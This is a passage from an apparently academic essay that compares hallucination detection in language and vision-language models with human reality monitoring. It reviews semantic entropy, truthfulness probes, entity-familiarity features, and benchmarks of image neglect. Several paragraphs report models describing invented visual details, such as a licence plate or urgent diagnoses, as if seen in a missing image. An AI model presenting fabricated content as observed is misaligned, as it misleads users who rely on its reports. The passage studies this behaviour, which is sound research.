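Michel thinks the signal-to-noise ratio is probably the brain's most important cue for telling whether a signal comes from the world. Semantic entropy seems to use a similar cue. The random draws act as noise, and a meaning that stays the same across them looks like a signal.

Repetition is a good way to remove noise. In the earlier model of healthy vision, activity passes the criterion on 84% of trials with a light and 16% of trials without one. The chance that it passes on three independent trials in a row is about 60% with a light, but only 0.4% without one. An arbitrary error by a language model, like a neuron's chance firing with nothing in view, probably won't recur in the same form.

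However, a reality monitor has to classify a signal when it arrives, usually without waiting for repeats. Michel's ratio compares the strength of one state with an assumed background, whereas semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies across many runs. A single run has no such variation. A defender of the comparison could reply that every run starts from the same probabilities, so the samples estimate something the network computed before sampling began. Kossen's probes support this reply because they can predict the entropy before the answer begins. They also come closer than sampling to meeting the internal access requirement, although their success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

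Even so, the entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, whereas the reality monitor evaluates a particular signal. All ten page numbers share the value 0.90, including the six that are right. This is more specific than a feverish person's general caution, but it doesn't identify which answer to reject, so it falls short of the reference requirement. The score in the style of *SelfCheckGPT* applies to a particular answer (0.4 for 348 and 0.9 for 412), but computing it requires only the text of the answers, not the state that produced them.

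The Beatles example limits the analogy in another way. The model's answers vary because it is choosing among facts it has learned, as a brain's perceptions would vary if a person looked at four real people in turn. A monitor that treated this variation as noise would reject accurate perceptions.

Repetition also can't remove a stable signal that has the wrong source. A language model that invents page 412 in all ten samples passes a sampling check. Similarly, someone whose imagery always exceeded Dijkstra and Fleming's reality threshold would report a grating on every blank trial. People seem to have a similar limitation. Some models treat human confidence as the probability of giving the same response again, and confidence did not separate imagined gratings from real ones in the experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues.

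A model that copies 348 from a memo every time and one that recalls it from training every time both have an entropy of 0, so low entropy is little help in identifying an answer's origin. High entropy is not much more informative, because it indicates uncertainty without identifying the cause (*Self-Attention as Transport*, 2026).

A developer could measure the entropy with and without the memo, as Kossen and colleagues did with trivia passages. Much lower entropy with the memo would suggest that the memo had determined the answer. But the evidence about the answer's origin would come from removing the memo. If the model had also learned the page in training, the entropy might be 0 both times.

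## Classifiers that read truth or familiarity from a model's activations

Repeated sampling misses an invented page number if the model gives the same one every time. But the network may compute an invented page number differently from a remembered one. If so, a classifier trained on its activations could flag the answer in a single run, without reference documents.

### How to build a factuality probe

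*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gave a reason to expect such a difference. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to add that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to the other planets. A model that predicts text well should therefore represent whether the last statement was true. It can still write falsehoods, partly because it produces one word at a time and can't take any back. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to finish correctly, and GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

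To build their probe, they collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. Most of the true ones came from tables of facts. To make a false one, they swapped in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a language model and recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer at the final word. They then trained the probe, a small neural network, to predict from these activations whether the statement was true. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth each time, so the probe could not succeed just by learning which statements about cities are true.

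Many later probes are linear, which makes them even simpler. They compute

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b at −1, the sum would be 1.5 and p about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for hallucinated text and low for accurate text.

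On the topics left out of training, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers were right 71% of the time on average with the model OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The scores for Llama 2 ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, perhaps because its training text contained less about the elements. Llama 2's middle layer gave the best results, and its last layer gave only 71%. The same kind of classifier was right only 54% of the time when it was given sentence encodings from another model, BERT, so the wording of the statements was little help in telling true statements from false ones.

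Performance fell on statements that OPT had written itself. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 on 245 of these, but an accuracy of only 64%. The classifiers labeled about 70% of the statements true, but slightly under half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, so part of the problem was that the original threshold was too low.

### Reading the answer itself

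Whether a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." is right depends on one word, "Hartford". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe works better when it reads the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford". They tested four models on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, Mistral-7b-instruct, on trivia, on mathematics and on Winobias, which tests whether job stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

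| Evidence | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest score the model gave any token of the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The first row comes from activations computed before the model had written anything. Because there was no answer yet to evaluate, these activations must reflect how likely the model is to get such a question right.

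Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of truth, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. An AUROC of 0.4 became 0.6, so no result could fall below 0.5. The probes also rarely did better on a new dataset than a method that needs no probe. They transferred well only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. *Truth is Universal* (2024) argues instead that models have one general, linear representation of truth. Orgad's group accepts that more varied training data might improve transfer.

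*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) suggests that even a change in how researchers obtain the text can make a probe fail. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of examples, but the direction in activation space that separated those pairs scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on text that models had generated. The best direction for generated text was almost perpendicular to the one for the prepared pairs.

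The same work found that complex probes did worse than a well-tuned linear one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that adding trainable inputs to the model improved on standard linear probes, at least on questions like those used in training. But a better probe design won't help much if the signal changes with the task.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and a single score would not show a reader which ones to doubt. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token during generation. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have a clear beginning and end. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

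The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which picked out the entities in models' answers and searched the web for evidence of each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if the evidence didn't support it or if Claude found too little to decide. In a test of the labeling, Claude caught 80.6% of planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The next table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe adds small trainable components to the model's layers, so its training partly shapes the activations it reads.

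| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions came from datasets kept out of training, so the probes seem to transfer better than Orgad's results would suggest, although their training questions already covered many subjects. Training on long answers seems to help. Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

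A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of the genuine entities in long factual answers, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the invented ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag 72 of them along with 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested a program that stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

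The method isn't designed to catch false combinations of real entities, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling. Its main practical advantage is speed. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that similar probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.3 seconds.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

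None of these results shows that the model uses the information the probes read. There is better evidence that it uses one narrower kind of information, namely whether it recognises a name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes an entity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many fixed patterns, called features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then gave each feature a separation score, the difference between how often it was active on the two groups. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones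 would score 0.85.

Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names, across all four kinds of entity. An unknown-name feature was active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (supposedly a Beatles song).

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's pattern d to the activations x at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

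x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name pattern made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, when it would otherwise have declined. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could produce the unknown-name pattern. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

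The unknown-name pattern seems to work partly by blocking recall. Certain attention heads fetch facts about an entity from the activations at its name, and adding the pattern made them attend to the name less, even when the model knew the entity. The researchers found the features in the version of Gemma without chat training. Developers later trained the chat version to decline some questions, and this training apparently used an existing mechanism.

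Researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model's known-entity features suppress a default refusal. Any question from a user activates features that represent being unable to answer, and a familiar name inhibits them. The researchers could make Claude act as if it knew something it didn't, or as if it didn't know something it did, by changing the features directly.

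This circuit can fail when a name is only half familiar. A blog review, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When a user asks for one of his papers, his name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer, and the model may then name a paper he didn't write. The stored fact can also be wrong even when the model recognizes the name. The forum post reports that Gemma 2 2B, prompted in Arabic, confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that changing the familiarity features affects this wrong answer in the same way as right ones.

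### What the probes pick up

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones could be detecting truth, the question's difficulty, the subject's familiarity or the process that produced the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reflect the process, specifically whether the model is recalling stored information, regardless of whether the answer is true.

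Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of error. In the first, a model has no stored information about a woman called Brenda Johnston but gives her birthplace as Portland. In the second, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu, because it has learned a real association between "Barack Obama" and "Chicago", which often occur together in training text.

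To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts to each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the place where the model answers, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table shows how well four kinds of evidence distinguished each kind of error from correct answers by Llama 3.

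| Evidence | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, in the last row, require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe does. Recognising obscure subjects could therefore explain much of a probe's success on ordinary questions.

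The weak results for associated errors are partly due to how the researchers selected them. These errors had to depend on the name more than the average correct answer did, so they were bound to resemble correct recall in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the final token, two tests that played no part in the selection, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers. The best probe's 0.69 is still well above chance, so the activations must reflect more than recall.

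Orgad's results fit this account in one respect. Her team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but poor at identifying questions to which it mostly gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A strong false association would produce this kind of repeated error.

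Another of their experiments is hard to explain by difficulty or familiarity alone. They used a probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question, so the question's difficulty and the obscurity of its subject were the same for every answer. This improved accuracy on all three datasets they tried. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 points, came on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The wrong answer was more probable on those questions, so the probe must have used something other than the answer's probability.

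Examples from Azaria and Mitchell's work also give mixed evidence on whether classifiers read truth or familiarity. Their classifier gave "The Earth is flat", a very familiar sentence, a 0.03 probability of being true. But it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, and 0.99 to the same statement in ordinary words. Most likely, a classifier learns whatever mixture of truth, familiarity and recall separates its training examples, which would also explain why it transfers poorly to tasks where the mixture is different.

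Associated errors matter less if the probe is meant to monitor where content came from. A probe that accepts "Chicago" may be right that the model recalled something, just as a reality monitor should accept two equal lines that look unequal. Such a probe would separate a remembered page number from an invented one, which the measures of context use could not do. But under the theory, both are internally generated, so the probe makes a distinction that the reality monitor does not.

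### Whose state, and whose verdict?

Probes read a network's activations, but they work almost as well on other models' writing, so it is unclear whether they meet the internal access requirement. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and tested it on text that the other four had written. AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text.

The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) read the activations of an "observer" model while it processes another model's text, so they need no access to the model that wrote it. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.76 overall, but about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of cases. The study did not test probes on the writing models' own activations, so it doesn't show how much that access would have helped.

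These results suggest that a probe draws heavily on the network's knowledge of the subject, which can be applied to text from any source, much as an expert spots a mistake in a colleague's brief. A probe that works on other models' text therefore shares some of the document checks' weakness on the internal access requirement. It meets that requirement more clearly when it detects something about how the answer arose, such as a lack of recall.

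Probes do better than semantic entropy on reference, because a probe's score at the token "412" applies to that number in that sentence rather than to the question as a whole. Orgad used probe scores to choose among answers to the same question, which shows that the scores can distinguish one answer from another. However, the engineer's program records which token a score belongs to, and nothing in the model has to connect the two.

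The score also gets its meaning from outside the model, through the labels used to train the probe. Obeso's probes estimate whether Claude would have failed to find support for an entity, because their labels recorded that. With other labels, the same equation could detect rudeness. Relying on outside labels doesn't by itself disqualify the probes. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network also learns from supplied labels, and a brain's monitor would have to learn or evolve from the results of its mistakes. But the rest of the brain would use the monitor's output as an assessment of a signal, whereas a probe's output has no such role until a developer connects it to something.

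The familiarity circuit has the advantage here because it is part of the model, works on the model's own activations, and affects whether the model answers without an engineer having to interpret its output. But it classifies the name in the question, usually before the model has produced an answer, so recognizing Karpathy's name can lead the model to answer with an invented paper. A reality monitor would also have to judge where the paper's title came from, which the circuit doesn't do. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what Claude knows, or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

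Features of this kind may not even represent the model's own state. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in an earlier Gemma model, that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on a news report of a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The feature seems to represent that something is unknown, whether to the model or to someone else. In the news report, at least, that is a first-order representation of the world, whereas the theory requires a higher-order representation.

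## Images against language habits in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, so it is a closer parallel to perception than a model that receives only text. If it describes a photograph of a plate and adds a fork that isn't there, only the plate in its description came from the image.

### From image patches to words

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual three-part design of vision-language models. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connector, often a single linear layer, converts these lists into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, processes these tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

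In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can use information only from earlier tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore contain nothing from the question. The answer can depend on the visual tokens, the question and everything the decoder learned in training.

A vision-language model's language prior is what it would say from word statistics alone, whatever the image shows. Forks often accompany plates in text, so "fork" is a likely word in a description of a meal. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a case where a model described a painting of a dog in a chair and added a dining table and a fork. They also found that as they added random noise to a picture of a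 black banana, models assigned less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". Such habits also come from the training photographs, which show some objects together more often than others.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training tolerates a model that neglects the image. Training reduces a loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the right answers. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

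H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image V is also known. Suppose a training set contains 100 questions about the colour of a banana, each with a photograph that shows the colour clearly, and the answer is yellow for 95 and black for 5. Ignoring the photographs raises a model's average loss by only 0.20 nats per question. If the questions were about balloons in five equally common colours, ignoring the photographs would raise it by 1.61 nats. Training therefore pushes the model much less strongly to use the image when the question is about bananas.

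### CHAIR and POPE

Researchers call the invented fork an object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares captions with people's labels and descriptions of the same photographs. It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a model writes one sentence about each of two photographs. The first sentence mentions a pizza and a table that are in the photograph and a fork that isn't. The second mentions a dog and a frisbee that are both there. CHAIR_i is 1/5 because one of the five objects mentioned is absent, and CHAIR_s is 1/2 because one of the two sentences mentions an absent object.

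These scores depend on how the researcher words the request for a caption, and they favour short captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image, and half are about absent objects. The absent objects may be chosen at random, because they are common in photographs generally, or because they often appear with something in the picture. The last type is the hardest, and an example is asking about a fork when the picture shows a plate but no fork. On one set of photographs, Leng and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with random objects to 79.0% with objects of the last type.

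A model can answer a POPE question correctly without using the image. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step until the outlines of objects disappeared. On RePOPE, a 2025 revision of POPE, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of these were right. This doesn't show that the models didn't use the clear pictures, because a model might detect a chair in the clear picture and guess "yes" for the blurred one, much as Lewis's censor would keep an experience the same if the scene changed.

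### Missing, wrong and altered images

More recent tests remove the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories from X-rays to paintings, and gave models only the text. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when they were also instructed to rely on the visual evidence.

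The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas license plate "BYR 3342" and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When it was asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with no image attached, it named diseases much more often than it called the image normal, and some of the diseases would have required urgent treatment. Chat applications built on these models, which date from 2025, acknowledged missing images more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the request largely removed this difference.

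Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Part of this is luck, since one benchmark consists of yes/no questions, where guessing is right half the time. They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat both the large vision-language models and human radiologists on new questions, which luck is less likely to explain.

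A fairer test left out every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, the accuracy of GPT-5.1 with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The model had answered all the remaining questions wrongly from the text alone, and it may have kept preferring those answers when given the image, which could explain a score below chance.

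Ahmed and colleagues tested open models with blank and mismatched images as well as correct ones. When the image didn't support the question, the models answered as if it did in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only about 60% of the judge model's mirage verdicts in a sample. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't determine what a model does with them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models to decline when they received such images. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

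| Image supplied with the question | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From an unrelated subject | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining errors involve images that differ from the right one only in their details, such as another patient's X-ray. The model needed training on wrong images to improve. Training it on correct images alone raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Teaching it to decline unanswerable questions about correct images didn't help either, leaving the rate at 77%.

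Altering one detail of a picture can show whether a model uses that detail. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and the same ostrich with a third leg, and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to count. It counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

### Visual contrastive decoding

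Leng and colleagues use the effect of a distorted image to correct the model as it writes. At each step the decoder gives every possible next word a score, which a program then converts into probabilities. Their method, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model once with the original image and once with a copy covered in noise. The second run shows which words the model favours when it can hardly see. The method combines the two:

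corrected score = (1 + a) · (score with the image) − a · (score with the distorted image)

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and Leng and colleagues normally use 1. Suppose the picture shows a dog in a park and the next word could be "dog" or "frisbee".

| Word | Score with the image | Score with the distorted image | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 · 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
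| frisbee | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 · 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 |

Originally, "frisbee" was slightly ahead of "dog", with a probability of 55% counting only these two words. After the correction, "dog" led with 75%. The noise hardly changed the score for "frisbee", so most of that score came from language habits.

The corrected score also equals the score with the distorted image plus (1 + a) times the difference that the clear image makes. This is 0.5 + 2 · 1.5 for "dog" and 2.0 + 2 · 0.2 for "frisbee". The method therefore keeps the prior, counting it once, but counts the image's contribution twice.

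The correction alone could promote absurd words. If "xylophone" scored −1 with the image and −6 with the distorted one, its corrected score would be 4.0, higher than the score for "dog". Leng and colleagues therefore exclude any word whose probability with the original image is less than a tenth of the most probable word's. "Xylophone" has only about 4% of the probability of "frisbee", so the program drops it.

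On POPE, the method raised the F1 score by up to 7.4 points, but a higher F1 score doesn't always mean fewer hallucinations. The published precision and recall imply the following rates for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about objects that often appear with those in the image.

| Model | Decoding | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 73% | 15% |
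| LLaVA-1.5 | Contrastive | 83% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP | Ordinary | 79% | 27% |
| InstructBLIP | Contrastive | 79% | 20% |

With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5 detected more of the objects present in images but also reported more absent ones. Its sensitivity rose only from about 1.65 to 1.75, so most of the change came from a lower criterion for saying "yes". InstructBLIP, however, improved as intended.

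*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested other ways of altering the image, including lowering its resolution and editing its content, and found that the benefit varied widely across models and benchmarks. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that running the model a second time makes visual contrastive decoding much slower, and that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent.

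### Whether the encoder misses the detail or the decoder ignores it

A model that calls a red traffic light green may have failed to encode the colour, or may have encoded it without using it. Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how often each happens. The last step of a decoder converts activations into a score for every word. They applied this step to the visual tokens in every layer. If "red" outranks the other colours at the patches that cover the traffic light, the tokens contain evidence of red. For each layer, they computed the share of rival colours that ranked below the right one, then trained a simple classifier to combine these shares. A second classifier tested whether the tokens contained evidence of the traffic light itself.

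LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about colours, materials and shapes in more than 6,000 photographs. Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

The classifiers can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the share of errors in which the model's encoding contained the evidence. They made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the classifiers then found no evidence. If the classifiers found none in 16% of errors with the original pictures and in 70% with the blurred ones, the lower limit would be 1 − 0.16/0.70, or 77%. This assumes that the classifiers find no evidence at least as often when the encoding lacks it as they do with blurred pictures. The actual lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

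Making the models attend more to the object corrected a share of errors twice as large when the visual evidence was present as when it was missing. The models could therefore sometimes use that evidence. But the questions were simple, and an encoder may lose much more of the evidence when a question depends on fine detail.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with the ostriches. They trained a probe for each layer to read a count from the activations at the end of the question. When the model gave the usual count for an edited picture, the probe for at least one intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version. Later layers increasingly favoured the usual count. Testing many layers makes such cases easier to find, but Zhou and colleagues included only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate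 on new examples.

They then looked for the point at which the picture begins to affect the answer. One layer at a time, they copied the activations at the end of the question from a run with the edited picture into a run with the ordinary one. In the smaller model this had little effect until late in the decoder. At layer 27 of 36 the effect more than tripled, almost entirely in the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. Each swap replaced the activations at only one position, so after an early swap the attention heads could still fetch the original count from the ordinary picture's tokens. They may do this at layer 27, which would explain the jump.

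### A probe for answers that ignore the image

Veikherman's method requires the right answer and the object's location, so it can diagnose errors but can't serve as a detector in ordinary use. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from activations alone when a model neglects the image. They ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer with the image as mirage-like. If the model replied that it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer with the image as based on the image.

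Questions that lead to mirages may differ in topic or length from those that don't, and a probe could learn to detect these differences rather than mirages. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore had another model reword each question four times and looked for questions whose label changed with the wording. This gave them pairs of answers to nearly the same question about the same image, one labeled a mirage and the other not.

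On radiology questions, linear probes trained on such pairs were right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the answer text was right about 62% and 59% of the time. Probes given the difference between activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, but their task was probably easier because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image.

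The labels share a weakness with the blurring test. If a model uses a picture of a yellow banana to answer "yellow", but would have given the same answer without the picture, the answer is labeled "mirage-like". The probe therefore detects answers that the model would have given without the image, including some that it took from the image.

### Where image and expectation meet

Vision-language models meet the common code requirement, but only in part of the network. The connector puts image content into the format the decoder uses for words, which is why Veikherman and colleagues could read colour names from visual tokens. At the end of the question, a single probe could read either the count in the picture or the usual count from the same activations, so a model could in principle confuse the two there.

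In a vision-language model of the usual design, the question can't change the visual tokens, so asking the model to picture a fork leaves them as they were. In the brain, imagining a couch reactivates some of the neurons that respond to a real one. The model is more like a hypothetical brain that Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea considered, which has a separate set of neurons for imagining, at least until the model combines image and text.

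Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages nevertheless resemble imagery. They distinguish "textual biases", in which the model answers from the wording, from "spurious images", in which it forms false visual content in its activations and answers from that. Their indirect evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions, where the wording gave Ovis little help with the right answer. The researchers infer that the model was using something else. But the benchmarks also differ in subject and format, and the researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis. They found no sign of mirages in the encoder or connector. Their pairs could not have produced one there, because both members of a pair have the same image and these components never receive the question.

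Comparing two runs gives better evidence of a word's origin than either run alone, as it did when researchers removed sentences from a text context. The clear image added 1.5 to the score for "dog" and 0.2 to the score for "frisbee", and these differences are reasonable estimates of what the image contributed to each word. But contrastive decoding uses them only to choose a word. It doesn't classify any state of the model as seen or unseen, and after the choice nothing records that "dog" depended on the picture.

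A developer could keep the differences and use them to judge whether a word came from the image or from the prior. This would work for the dog but often fail for ordinary things. If the prior already gives "yellow" a high score for any banana, a clear picture of a yellow banana raises that score only slightly, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't seen the colour. Most of what people see is unsurprising, so a reality monitor that worked like this would reject much of it.

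The method also needs a second, altered input. A person can do something similar by closing their eyes, which hides a real couch but not an imagined one. Like Macbeth's attempt to grasp the dagger, this is a separate test of an experience that already seems real or unreal. The reality monitor has to classify the current signal without a second input. Ben-Levi's simpler probes also need only one run, but they are less accurate.

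### Expectation in human vision

Much of normal human vision relies on expectation, as in Gershman's account of the wallpaper at the edge of vision. The influence of the language prior on a vision-language model is therefore not necessarily a fault.

It is often right to rely on a prior when the evidence is poor. Suppose again that 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are black, and that a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a black banana as from a yellow one. The odds are then 95 to 10 in favour of yellow, so "yellow" is the better answer and has a probability of about 90%. If a clear picture favours black by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 5,000 to 95 in favour of black, which has a probability of about 98%. A prior causes an error when it still determines the answer despite good evidence against it.

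By that standard the ostrich answers are errors, since the third leg was clearly visible and the network had often encoded the correct count. Contrastive decoding is more consistent with the objection than the phrase "subtracting the prior" suggests, because it keeps the prior and gives the image more weight. But a is fixed, so the method exaggerates weak evidence as well as strong. With a at 1, the blurred picture's evidence of 2 to 1 would count as 4 to 1. An ideal observer would adjust the weight to the picture's quality, and so would a monitor that used the signal-to-noise ratio.

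When there is no image, a model has only its prior, and "yellow" is a sensible guess about an unseen banana. The mistake is to present the guess as something in the picture, so expectation doesn't excuse the license plate either. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a mirage can be more accurate than an acknowledged guess even though it is wrong about its source. Human vision may make a similar mistake at the edge of the visual field, but any simulated detail there fills in a scene that the person partly sees. Someone who looked at a blank card, by contrast, would normally notice that it had no license plate on it.

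## Whether models can tell their own content from what they were given

The models that described missing pictures presented invented details as things they had seen, but Asadi and colleagues did not ask them where the details came from. Other researchers have asked models this. Some used the word-pair task from psychology, and others planted content inside the network so they could check the model's answer against a known source.

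### The word-pair task in a conversation

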